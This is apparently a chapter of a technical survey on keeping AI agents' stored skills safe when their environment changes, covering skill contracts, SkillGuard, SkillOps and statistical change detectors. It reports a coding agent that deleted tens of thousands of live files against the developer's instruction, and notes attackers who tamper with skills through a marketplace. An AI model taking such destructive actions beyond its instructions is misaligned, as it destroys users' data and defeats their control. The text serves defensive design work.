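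An attacker's change may look to the agent like any other update, but it is aimed at the skill. The attacker can look for the change that does the most damage, like the adversary in robust planning who picks the worst dynamics. A good record under ordinary updates is therefore weak evidence that a skill would withstand a deliberate one. How often attackers do this is unknown. The survey's main case study, a campaign that spread malicious skills through an online marketplace, illustrates four of the six threats but not this one.

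Jiang and colleagues recommend that authors sign their skills and that users stay on a specific version. Both measures protect against tampering with the skill file, but this attack leaves the file unchanged. Staying on one version can even prolong the danger, because it also blocks any update that would repair an outdated skill. Jiang and colleagues' other proposals suit this attack better: monitoring how skills behave in use, requiring approval for each action until a skill has a good record, and reducing its autonomy after a single violation.

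## Writing a skill's preconditions as testable contracts

The function that shares a report relies on the sharing window defaulting to "my team", but that assumption appears nowhere in its code. A *contract* is a written statement of what a skill assumes about its environment, in a form that a program can test. With one, the agent could check the default before each use. The idea comes from software engineering, and two of its advocates argued that it would probably have saved Ariane 5.

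### The missing line in the Ariane code

*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) describes three kinds of statement that belong in a contract. A *precondition* must be true before a routine starts, and the caller must ensure that it is. A *postcondition* is what the routine guarantees in return. An *invariant* must remain true. For the ledge walk, the precondition is the limit on the chance of a fall per step, the postcondition is that the robot reaches the far side, and an invariant might be that its feet stay within the width of the ledge.

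The Ariane software needed the horizontal bias to fit into 16 bits. Jézéquel and Meyer point out that this requirement stood in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts, it would have been a line at the top of the conversion routine:

`require horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

Jézéquel and Meyer say that stating this precondition as a contract would "probably" have prevented the crash. Engineers can switch such checks on during testing, which might have caught the error. They can also leave them on in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the processor had time to spare. Their main reason is that contracts become part of a component's documentation, so a competent review team would have compared every call with its precondition and found that Ariane 5 didn't meet this one.

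Leaving the check on in flight wouldn't have helped anyway, because the unit shut down after any error, including a failed check.

### Someone has to write it and test it

Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that every step of the main argument could have failed. The Ariane engineers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. They might also have written it incorrectly. In the web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, the example routine takes an integer, although the number that caused the failure was floating-point. The printed version has the right type. Both versions lack a lower limit, although a large negative number would also cause a failure.

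Even if a precondition is correct, someone has to compare it with the new rocket. The unit's specification didn't include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so its reviewers wouldn't have had the data to do this, and a check that ran during testing would have passed. Garlington preferred to test the whole system on the real flight path, which doesn't require a contract.

Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, objected that "No language can force people to do things right." Jézéquel published that comment on his web page and conceded there that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary. He wrote that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new.

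The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Garlington quotes a passage from the inquiry report that says every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, and that such a declaration would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. A contract couldn't have supplied the missing trajectory data, but it would have replaced the vague question of whether the old unit suited the new rocket with a question about a number. An engineer who tried to answer that question would have found that the data were missing. This only works if someone writes the contract and someone else tries to answer the question.

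### How SkillGuard extracts a contract

Few people will write and test contracts by hand for hundreds of agent skills. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that reads an existing skill file, writes its contracts and tests them.

Suppose a skill that draws charts for a weekly report mentions version 2.1 of chartkit, an invented package, in two places. One is a comment, "layout first tried with chartkit 2.1". The other is an installation command, "pip install chartkit==2.1", which requires exactly that version. Programmers call this a pinned dependency.

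1. **Extract.** SkillGuard searches the file for 15 families of patterns, such as web addresses, version numbers and the names of configuration files. A language model adds assumptions that patterns can't capture, such as the expected format of a reply. Both mentions of 2.1 go on the list.
2. **Filter.** The model labels each mention as operational, if the skill relies on it, or incidental. The pinned dependency is operational and the comment is incidental. Each record holds a type, a label, a value and the passage it came from, and a skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
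3. **Check.** The package registry withdraws version 2.1 and offers 3.0. SkillGuard compares this change with the operational records only. It reports a violation if the types are compatible and the old value matches the recorded one, either exactly or in enough of its words. The comment never reaches this step.
4. **Repair.** A language model receives the failed record with the old and new values and writes two corrected versions of the skill. SkillGuard keeps the first that contains the new value and no longer contains the old one.

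A simpler monitor would check every version number it found. It would raise the same alarm for a skill that had only the comment, even though that skill would still work.

The final test is cruder than the filter. If the old value is just "2.1", the test rejects a repair that sensibly leaves the comment unchanged. It also doesn't check whether chartkit 3.0 draws the same charts. Fan and colleagues accept these limits and describe the test as a check on substituted values, not a proof that the skill is correct.

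### DriftBench and the missing false alarms

To test SkillGuard, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench from 49 software-engineering skills. It has 880 test cases, each pairing a skill with a possible change. In 281 cases the change breaks something the skill depends on, and in the other 599 it doesn't.

| Kind of pair | Number | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated drift | 174 | A language model proposed a change that breaks the skill |
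| Real drift | 107 | Package registries and change logs recorded it |
| Identical copy | 49 | Nothing |
| Reformatted skill | 300 | Only the layout |
| Harmless change | 250 | A value that the skill doesn't rely on |

People checked a random fifth of the pairs and corrected details in 14 of them, but never had to change whether a pair counted as drift.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 pairs without drift, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%. In over half of those pairs, nothing changed except perhaps the layout, so they are easy. The 250 harmless changes test the filter better, and for them the upper limit is 1.5%.

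Monitors that probe every value without filtering had a false-alarm rate of 40%, but this is hard to compare directly with results on DriftBench because the probes must have run on a different mix of pairs. Fan and colleagues report that the probes found 30% of drifts and that 60% of their alarms were right. With DriftBench's mix, a 40% false-alarm rate would make only about 26% of alarms right. Avoiding false alarms is also easier for a monitor that detects few drifts. A plain text comparison raised no false alarms but found only 30% of drifts.

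SkillGuard found 76% of 42 drifts with the best of five language models, and between 24% and 62% with the other four. Because the sample is small, the true figure for the best model could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages for each type of drift.

| Type of drift | Cases | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
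| New version number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Changed programming interface | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Updated dependency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Changed configuration | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Discontinued feature | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Changed login method | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed data format | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 32 | 25 |

SkillGuard does best when a repair means swapping one value for another. It repaired none of the cases with a new login method, which can require new steps in a new order. It also missed a third of the configuration changes, the largest group, which includes changed defaults.

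Locating the fault makes a stale skill much easier to repair. When a language model was told only that a skill was stale, it fixed 2 of 20 skills (10%) in one attempt. When it was given the failed contract, it fixed 25 of 32 (78%). SkillGuard had detected only those 32 of the 42 drifts, so it found and fixed 60% overall. The model fixed 12 of 20 when given a plain description of the change and no contract, and 16 of 20 with three rounds of self-correction. Neither rate differs from SkillGuard's 78% by more than chance could explain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model what changed, and a contract is one way to find that out.

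### What 86% precision means for live skills

In those tests SkillGuard received a list of changes, but in real use it has to look for evidence of them itself, in package registries and responses from web addresses. Fan and colleagues ran it this way on 49 real skills after deciding which ones counted as stale.

| | SkillGuard raised an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale skills | 12 | 10 | 22 |
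| Up-to-date skills | 2 | 25 | 27 |

The 86% precision is 12 correct alarms out of 14. An engineer who receives an alarm should take it seriously, though with so few alarms the true precision could be as low as 60%. Of the 35 skills that raised no alarm, 10 (about 29%) were stale, and precision doesn't account for these misses.

Fan and colleagues reviewed the two false alarms and decided that both were genuine drifts, but they kept the lower figure. One was a moved documentation page, which their introduction describes as a change that may be harmless, so the line between operational and incidental is partly a matter of judgement. In a separate check on 200 mentions, SkillGuard recognized 83% of those that people had labelled operational. It ignores the other 17%, so a later change to one of them raises no alarm.

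Some drifts also leave no public evidence. A registry lists package versions, but not a company's default sharing setting or how slippery a ledge is. For the same reason, SkillGuard can miss changes in behaviour, data formats and login methods, as well as any assumption that only shows up when the skill runs.

Fan and colleagues favoured precision because engineers stop reading a monitor that raises too many false alarms. That is sensible for routine maintenance, where a missed drift means a failed task and a later repair. For a skill that can delete data, a missed drift does far more harm than a false alarm, so the absence of a SkillGuard alert shouldn't count as permission to run it. In a simulation, trial runs of each skill found every drift with no false alarms, but this assumed a complete working copy of the environment. A trial run of a deletion skill is safe only if that copy is separate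 from the live system, which the PocketOS agent had wrongly assumed was true of staging.

### SkillOps and the upkeep of a whole library

SkillGuard compares one skill at a time with the outside world. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses contracts to find faults within a library, such as duplicates and skills whose outputs don't fit the next skill's inputs. Each contract has five parts, shown here for the report-sharing function.

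| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Preconditions | The report exists and the account may share it |
| O | Operation | The code that clicks "Share" and "Confirm" |
| A | Artifact, the typed output | A shared report |
| V | Validator, a test of that output | A colleague's account can open the report |
| F | Known failure modes | A pop-up covers "Confirm" |

A maintenance program merges duplicate skills, removes little-used ones that have a duplicate, and copies missing scripts and validators from near-identical skills. It also inserts converters where one skill's output has the wrong type for the next. It works almost entirely by fixed rules, so it rarely calls a language model.

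Song and colleagues tested seven existing agents with the same library before and after maintenance, using 185 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark.

| Agent | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and similarity search | 38.2% | 41.1% | +2.90 |
| SkillWeaver | 41.3% | 43.8% | +2.46 |
| Similarity search | 32.3% | 33.4% | +1.12 |
| Keyword search | 41.8% | 42.8% | +1.00 |
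| Dependency graph | 42.8% | 43.6% | +0.80 |
| Language-model planner | 49.8% | 50.3% | +0.50 |
| ReAct | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.00 |

The largest gain was about five tasks. ReAct, which receives the entire library in its prompt, gained nothing. Agents that search for skills by their text gain from a cleaner library because they retrieve fewer bad candidates, but the language-model planner already filters out some of them. According to the paper's conclusion, maintenance may conflict with agents that repair their own skills, but SkillWeaver, the only such agent in the table, had the second-largest gain.

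SkillOps can also plan tasks itself. It succeeded on 79.5% of them, compared with 70.6% for the best competitor. However, in a separate comparison, a language-model planner with the same structured task details also reached 79.5%.

A task counted as a success only if the agent's plan matched a reference sequence exactly, so the results are evidence that a tidier library helps an agent plan. They don't measure whether contracts prevent harm, because the agents never acted in a changed environment.

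### Effects, authority and undoing

The report-sharing function could meet every part of this contract and still make the report public, because the contract only specifies when the skill will work. A *safety contract* must also specify what the skill may affect, on whose authority it acts, and whether anyone can undo the result.

Some recent designs cover parts of this. The skill-generation prompt in *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) asks for every state change to be declared as a side effect, and the tests in *Skill-V* (2026) can include forbidden behaviours. A list of side effects would have to include "gives people access to the report", which at least prompts someone to ask which people. But such entries are optional in most formats. *Contractual Skills* (2026) warns that short skill files can hide this kind of information, and cites an analysis of 40,285 public skills that found risks including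 system-level actions.

An agent's authority to act can also expire. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which approvals for consequential actions apply to a single version, because code had once changed after someone approved it. Each skill file also states which tools the agent may use, what it may not change and when it must stop. Some of these prohibitions are not enforced outside the agent, so, like SkillHarness's risk guards, they work only if the model follows them.

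How to undo an action is the hardest part to specify. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets tools carry labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that these labels don't specify how to reverse an action. For example, "destructive" applies both to deleting a spare copy and to deleting the only copy.

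Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those, such as disclosure to outsiders, that no backup can reverse. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

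Grigorev's course platform failed the second requirement because only the cloud provider could reach the surviving copy. The public report fails the third requirement once a stranger opens it.

Restoring a saved copy of a whole file can erase edits that someone else has made since the copy was saved. This happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, and restoring the file only if nobody else had changed it avoided the problem.

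The record also has to exist before the action, so each tool in *CoAgent* (2026) has three stages: the first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second acts, and the third can restore the old state. A tool that sends email or makes payments can't have the third stage, so the system marks it as unrecoverable. Such designs are rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

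### A contract for deleting files

In September 2026 Claude Code was rebuilding a test copy of a developer's files when it deleted about 48,000 live ones, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent followed them into the live project as if they were ordinary folders. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that it deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The developer had told it to leave the originals alone. The deletion also destroyed the stored file history that could have restored them.

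A clean-up routine like this is a natural candidate for a skill library because it works on any test copy without junctions. A safety contract for it could read as follows.

| Part | What the contract requires | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The folder is a test copy made for this task | Compare it with a record written when the agent made the copy |
| May affect | Only the files on that record | Refuse if the list of files to delete contains any others |
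| May not affect (invariant) | Anything stored outside the folder | Look up each file's real location just before deleting it, and never follow a junction |
| Authority | The developer approved this list of files | Cancel the approval if the list changes, and use an account that can't alter the live project |
| Undo | The developer can restore every file for 30 days | Save copies where the skill can't delete them, and verify them before deleting anything |
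| Postcondition | The test copy is gone and the live project is unchanged | Compare the live project's files with a list made beforehand |
| Stopping rule | Stop if any check fails or can't run | Delete nothing further and ask the developer |

Before restoring a file, the developer's software should check that nobody has put a newer one in its place. Ordinary software, not the language model, should run all such checks.

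With this contract, the agent would have stopped at the first junction, because the junction's real location was in the live project. That claim has the same weakness as Jézéquel and Meyer's claim about Ariane. A rule about junctions is easy to write after reading about the accident, but an author who had never encountered a junction would probably have left it out.

Other parts of the contract don't depend on anyone thinking of junctions. The list of 55,550 files wouldn't have matched a record of about 7,300. The restricted account couldn't have deleted live files by any route. Even if the backup step had followed the junctions too, it would have saved the live files before the agent deleted them. Limiting what a skill can do therefore protects better against an unforeseen change than listing the changes its author can imagine, though someone still has to set up the account and test the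 backup.

Some deletions must be permanent. If a customer asks a company to erase their data, keeping a copy for 30 days might defeat the purpose. The undo clause for a skill that permanently deletes data should read "none", and a named person should approve the exact list of files before each run.

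## Detecting changed dynamics from experience

A robot has to infer how slippery a ledge is from what happens when it moves, by comparing each outcome with what it would expect under the old dynamics. It can't look this up in advance, whereas a contract for deleting files works because ordinary software can check each condition before the skill runs.

### From one surprise to an alarm

The basic detector predicts the next state using dynamics learned when the skill was safe, and scores how badly the prediction fits the actual next state. It adds each score to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It uses a total because one poor prediction is weak evidence that the dynamics have changed, since the robot falls once in a thousand steps even on a dry ledge.

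The classic way to keep the total is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let p(x) be the probability of an event x under the old dynamics and q(x) its probability under the new ones. In the version that *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives, the total after step k is

$$c_k=\max\Big(0,\;c_{k-1}+\ln\frac{q(x_k)}{p(x_k)}\Big)$$

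and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold b. Events that are more likely under the new dynamics raise the total, and events that are less likely lower it. The total never drops below zero, so a long safe summer doesn't count in the ledge's favour on the first day of ice.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b, while the average delay is about b/D. Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

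$$D=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

which is the average evidence that each step adds once the change has happened. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold, so caution is cheap when each step supplies plenty of evidence and expensive when it supplies little.

*Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) cites Lorden's proof that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. The proof assumes that the detector has the correct q, so someone has to know the new dynamics in advance.

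### Waiting for falls or counting slips

Suppose the robot's engineers will accept roughly one false alarm per 10,000 steps. The time between false alarms grows as e^b, so they set the alarm threshold b to ln 10,000, or about 9.21. The robot can look for ice by counting either its falls or small, harmless slips.

| Signal | Share of steps, dry | Share of steps, icy | Evidence per icy step | Average steps to an alarm |
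|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.1% | 2% | 0.041 nats | 224 |
| Harmless slips | 5% | 30% | 0.324 nats | 28 |

When falls are the only signal, the robot falls about 4.5 times over about 24 crossings before the alarm goes off. Each fall adds 3.0 to the evidence total, and each safe step subtracts 0.019.

The threshold of 9.21 is stricter than it has to be for such a rare event. Three falls in a row add only 8.99, so it takes at least four falls close together to trigger an alarm, and false alarms on a dry ledge would be more than a million steps apart. A threshold of 4 would raise the false alarm rate to about one per 11,000 steps but cut the detection delay on ice to about 107 steps. The robot would still fall about twice before the alarm.

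Slips are a better signal because they are harmless and common enough to count. The robot can also record them before it reaches the ledge. If the path to the ledge is 30 steps long and has iced over too, the alarm will usually go off before the robot takes a step above the drop. If only the ledge is icy, the robot will get no warning before it reaches it.

### Thresholds from ordinary errors

A robot that has never met ice has no q to put into the formula. Most detectors therefore leave out the ratio and score how unusual each transition is under the old dynamics alone. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the threshold for such a score. The detector records its errors on, say, 1,000 ordinary steps, sorts them and sets the threshold at the 950th. If later steps come from the same conditions, about 5% of them will exceed it, whatever shape the distribution of errors has. (Some shields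 use an adaptive version that keeps moving the threshold as new errors arrive.)

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents COTD, a detector built on this principle. It has five neural networks, each of which learns to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Their reconstruction errors are larger for unfamiliar transitions, and COTD flags a transition when all five errors exceed the threshold. The networks don't take the action as an input, because the robot's policy is fixed and the state already implies the action. A skill library would therefore need a separate detector for every skill.

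Prashant and colleagues say their threshold guarantees that the detector will catch a chosen share of changed transitions. But they calibrate it only on ordinary transitions, which by themselves can be used to limit false alarms but not to determine how large the errors will be after a change. To catch 95% of changes, the method sets the threshold so low that 95% of ordinary errors also exceed it. If changed transitions produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones, a single network will flag 95% of both. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-alarm rate and, to reduce it, require five networks to agree. This also makes a change easier to miss, so the guarantee for one network doesn't apply to the group.

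The COTD experiments used a simulated spacecraft landing, a four-legged robot, a pole on a cart and a pendulum, with 2,000 episodes for each. Half the episodes were unaltered. In a quarter, random disturbances changed the agent's actions, and in the remaining quarter the simulator used different physics, such as a different gravity or mass.

The usual measure for such tests is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed case has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

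For changed physics, COTD's AUROC ranged from 0.70 on the pendulum to 0.86 on the four-legged robot. The range was 0.63 to 0.85 for PEDM, an older detector that samples next states from several learned models of the dynamics and measures how far off the closest sample is. For disturbed actions, COTD's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.81. DEXTER, a detector that calculates 794 statistics from each short stretch of sensor readings, scored higher than COTD in three of the four environments.

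### Two statistics in place of 794

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced those 794 statistics to two. For each sensor, it calculates the average of the last ten readings and how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it. The average responds to a lasting shift, such as an arm that now hangs lower, while the similarity responds to a change in the signal's shape, such as a new wobble. An *isolation forest* then scores each pair of numbers by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest of the data, and DEEDEE averages the scores across sensors.

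Unlike COTD, DEEDEE doesn't predict the next state, so it trains in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a change in the environment from a change in the robot's behavior. A robot that walks faster because it has a new task may produce unusual averages even on an ordinary floor.

The tests used a pole on a cart and two simulated robot arms, with a fault that began partway through each episode. When the fault disturbed the dynamics with noise that carried over from step to step, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.79 across 12 conditions, compared with 0.70 for DEXTER. When one of the arms, Reacher, had a severe fault such as weakened actions or an outside force, PEDM scored 0.95 or more on four of the five faults, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

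Aljaafari and colleagues labeled the steps before the fault as normal and the steps after it as changed. This common way of testing a detector can make a useless one look good.

### The detector that measured the time

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in the spacecraft-landing simulation. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. The craft slows down, touches the ground and settles as it lands, so a detector's score can rise towards the end of a run, and be higher after step 166 than before it, even without a fault.

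They checked for this by scoring fault-free runs with every step from 166 onwards labelled as faulty. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories drift apart, still reached an AUROC of 0.812. They then compared each score from a faulty run with the score at the same step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. Under this *matched-time* comparison, the detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance. PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its apparent skill was real.

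In November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) cited this drop from 0.90 to 0.54 as the reason for using matched times throughout a larger study. The study covered 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Eight of the 15, including PEDM and the researchers' own method, flagged faults on runs that had none. In an early pilot without matched times, giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but in the full study the gain was 0.01.

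DEEDEE wasn't among the 15, so nobody has shown how much of its score comes from the same effect. DEXTER, the method most similar to it, passed the fault-free check and had a matched-time AUROC of 0.905, which is some reason to expect DEEDEE's results to hold up.

### Good rankings and late alarms

The table shows how the eight detectors did in the July benchmark, averaged over the nine faults. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay column uses each detector's own threshold, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

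| Detector | What it scores | Matched-time AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | How rare the readings are | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
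| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the readings | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average reading | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast trajectories drift apart | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the average | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

CUSUM's last place is consistent with Lorden's proof. This version adds up deviations from an average without using q, the information that makes the original rule so fast.

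PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal step in a validation set, and many faulty steps scored higher than normal ones but below that threshold. The November study set thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps exceeded them. PEDM then took 12.5 steps on average to raise an alarm, though on a different mix of faults and environments. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take only about 20. The same setting also produces about 25 false alarms in a normal run of 500 steps, so an engineer who wants to stop a skill at the first alarm couldn't use it.

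Changes in the dynamics were often harder to detect than broken sensors. Several detectors recognized noisy or missing readings almost perfectly. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the simulator multiplied every movement of the craft by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the multiplier was 1.15. The change that was hardest to detect affected the craft only while its main engine was firing. The best AUROC for that fault was 0.636, and PEDM didn't raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs. The fault would constantly affect a stored skill that relies on the main engine, but a monitor that pools evidence from all actions would dilute the evidence with data from actions the fault doesn't affect.

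The best method in the November study, ACTI, had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It measures how well a forward model predicts the next state from the current one, and how well a backward model predicts the current state from the next. Removing the backward model left the AUROC about the same and made alarms come two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. The largest improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at medium severity but lengthened the delay from 2 steps to 6. Like CUSUM, this averaging accumulates evidence over time.

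The figure of 0.958 is less relevant to changed dynamics than it looks, because three of the four faults behind it altered the recorded sensor readings. The fourth was a stuck actuator. On the landing craft, ACTI's AUROC was 0.805 when the movements were scaled and 0.724 when the scaling grew gradually.

### What a false-alarm guarantee leaves out

A threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm at each step can still allow many false alarms over a long run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether the dynamics still lie inside an uncertainty set and limits the chance of even one false alarm, however long the run lasts.

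The monitor does this by betting. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each step, chooses a multiplier for every possible next state. The expected multiplier must be at most 1 under all the dynamics in the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at 20.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells. Under the uncertainty set, each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. Then a wind starts to blow to the right, so moves right succeed 95% of the time and moves left 55%. For a move right, one permitted bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Under the old dynamics, this bet's expected multiplier is at most 0.995. In the wind, if the agent moves only right, the monitor's wealth grows to 20 in about 67 steps.

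The delay depends heavily on what the monitor bets on. With 13 cells and an agent that chose left 90% of the time, a monitor given the true dynamics needed about 130 steps. A monitor that learned a separate probability for every cell and action needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind separately in each cell. A monitor that used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome needed about 1,200. Also using the agent's position reduced this to about 350, because the monitor could then learn that outcomes to the right had become more common everywhere.

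When the agent chose left and right equally often, the monitor that used only the predicted likelihoods couldn't detect the wind. The model gives both moves a 75% chance of success, and the actual chances in the wind, 95% for one move and 55% for the other, also average 75%. This monitor has the same 5% limit on false alarms as the others, but that limit doesn't guarantee detection, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets it.

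A single step of a software skill can give much stronger evidence of a change. If a click has always opened the order list and now opens something else, that outcome had zero probability under the old dynamics, so Kurečka and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm at once. But this works only if the agent observes what changed, such as who can open a shared report.

### Changes that leave no trace

Sometimes no monitor can detect a change from the data the agent collects. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots in which one actuator has weakened but the current task never uses it. They call such a change *dormant*. The robot's observations are exactly as probable with the fault as without it, so waiting longer doesn't help, but a later task may depend on that actuator.

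Ice on the ledge doesn't affect the robot's experience while the robot takes the detour. This also makes it hard to bring a skill back into use. A robot that always takes the detour after an alarm collects no evidence from the ledge, so it can't learn from experience that the ice has melted.

Nguyen and Huynh's method addresses this by sending a short test movement to one actuator at a time and comparing the response with what a weakened actuator would produce. It chooses the next test by how much the result would matter for possible future tasks. The table compares the share of dormant faults it found in six simulated robots with the share found by picking tests at random from the same list.

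| Robot | Chosen tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 55.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Choosing the tests helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant. On the humanoid, the most complex of the six robots, the method found only one fault in six, while another way of choosing tests found somewhat more, 24%. Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one actuator has changed and that it has lost strength, so a test list built on those assumptions may miss other faults.

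Probing is itself risky when the change is dangerous. The robot could check the ledge for ice at little risk by pressing one foot against it while keeping its weight on solid ground, but there is no equally gentle way to test a delete button on a live system.

### Testing the condition a skill needs

Many detectable changes don't threaten safety. New paint on the floor, a heavier battery or a slightly slower motor may all change the dynamics without bringing any skill near its safety limit. An agent that stops using the affected skills after every such change will soon have none left.

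*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a model's expected loss has risen above its old level by more than a preset tolerance. If the change is harmless, the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a similar rule to the average risk so far. Both papers concern predictive models, but the rule suits stored skills well because a skill's cost limit already sets the tolerance.

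A betting monitor can directly test the ledge walk's precondition that the chance of a fall is at most 0.00202 per step. It multiplies its wealth by 9.9 after a fall and by 0.982 after a safe step. The expected multiplier is 1 when the chance of a fall is exactly 0.00202 and lower when the chance is lower, so wealth isn't expected to grow on any ledge that meets the precondition. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

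Suppose the rock wears smooth and the chance of a fall per step rises from 0.001 to 0.0018. The risk per crossing is then 1.8%, which is still acceptable. A test for any change would eventually raise an alarm, but this monitor probably never will. On ice, it raises an alarm after about 164 steps and 3.3 falls. It gains 0.028 nats of evidence per step, compared with 0.041 for a test against the original dry ledge, because a fall is less surprising on the worst acceptable ledge than on the original.

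The monitor needs to be restarted periodically because it loses wealth on dry days. After 1,000 dry steps it would have about a ten-millionth of its initial wealth, so it would take far longer to detect ice that formed then. Restarting it every morning solves this, but each restart adds another 1% chance of a false alarm.

The main weakness of this test is that it detects small breaches slowly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the delay is inversely related to how harmful the change is. If the chance of a fall is 0.003 per step, about 50% more than the precondition allows, even the best bet would need about 22,000 steps and 67 falls to reach 100, so a robot can't use its own falls to enforce a limit it is only just exceeding.

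A precondition is easier to test if it limits how often something harmless happens. Suppose engineers have established, on a low practice ledge, that the chance of a fall stays below 0.002 as long as the robot slips on no more than 10% of its steps. The contract can then state the precondition as a slip rate. On ice, where the robot slips on 30% of its steps, a monitor with the same 1% limit on false alarms would need about 30 steps to detect the violation, and the robot could take them all on safe ground.

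A monitor can also check whether the argument for a skill's safety still holds. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that is meant to show that a policy will keep a robot inside a safe region. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) checks a learned certificate against what the robot does, without a model of the dynamics. In tests with a robot arm, no fault-free run raised an alarm. With nothing to stop the arm, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe region, so stopping the arm for every fault would have needlessly interrupted the other 97. When the monitor is connected to the brakes, an alarm locks the arm's joints and the robot abandons its task.

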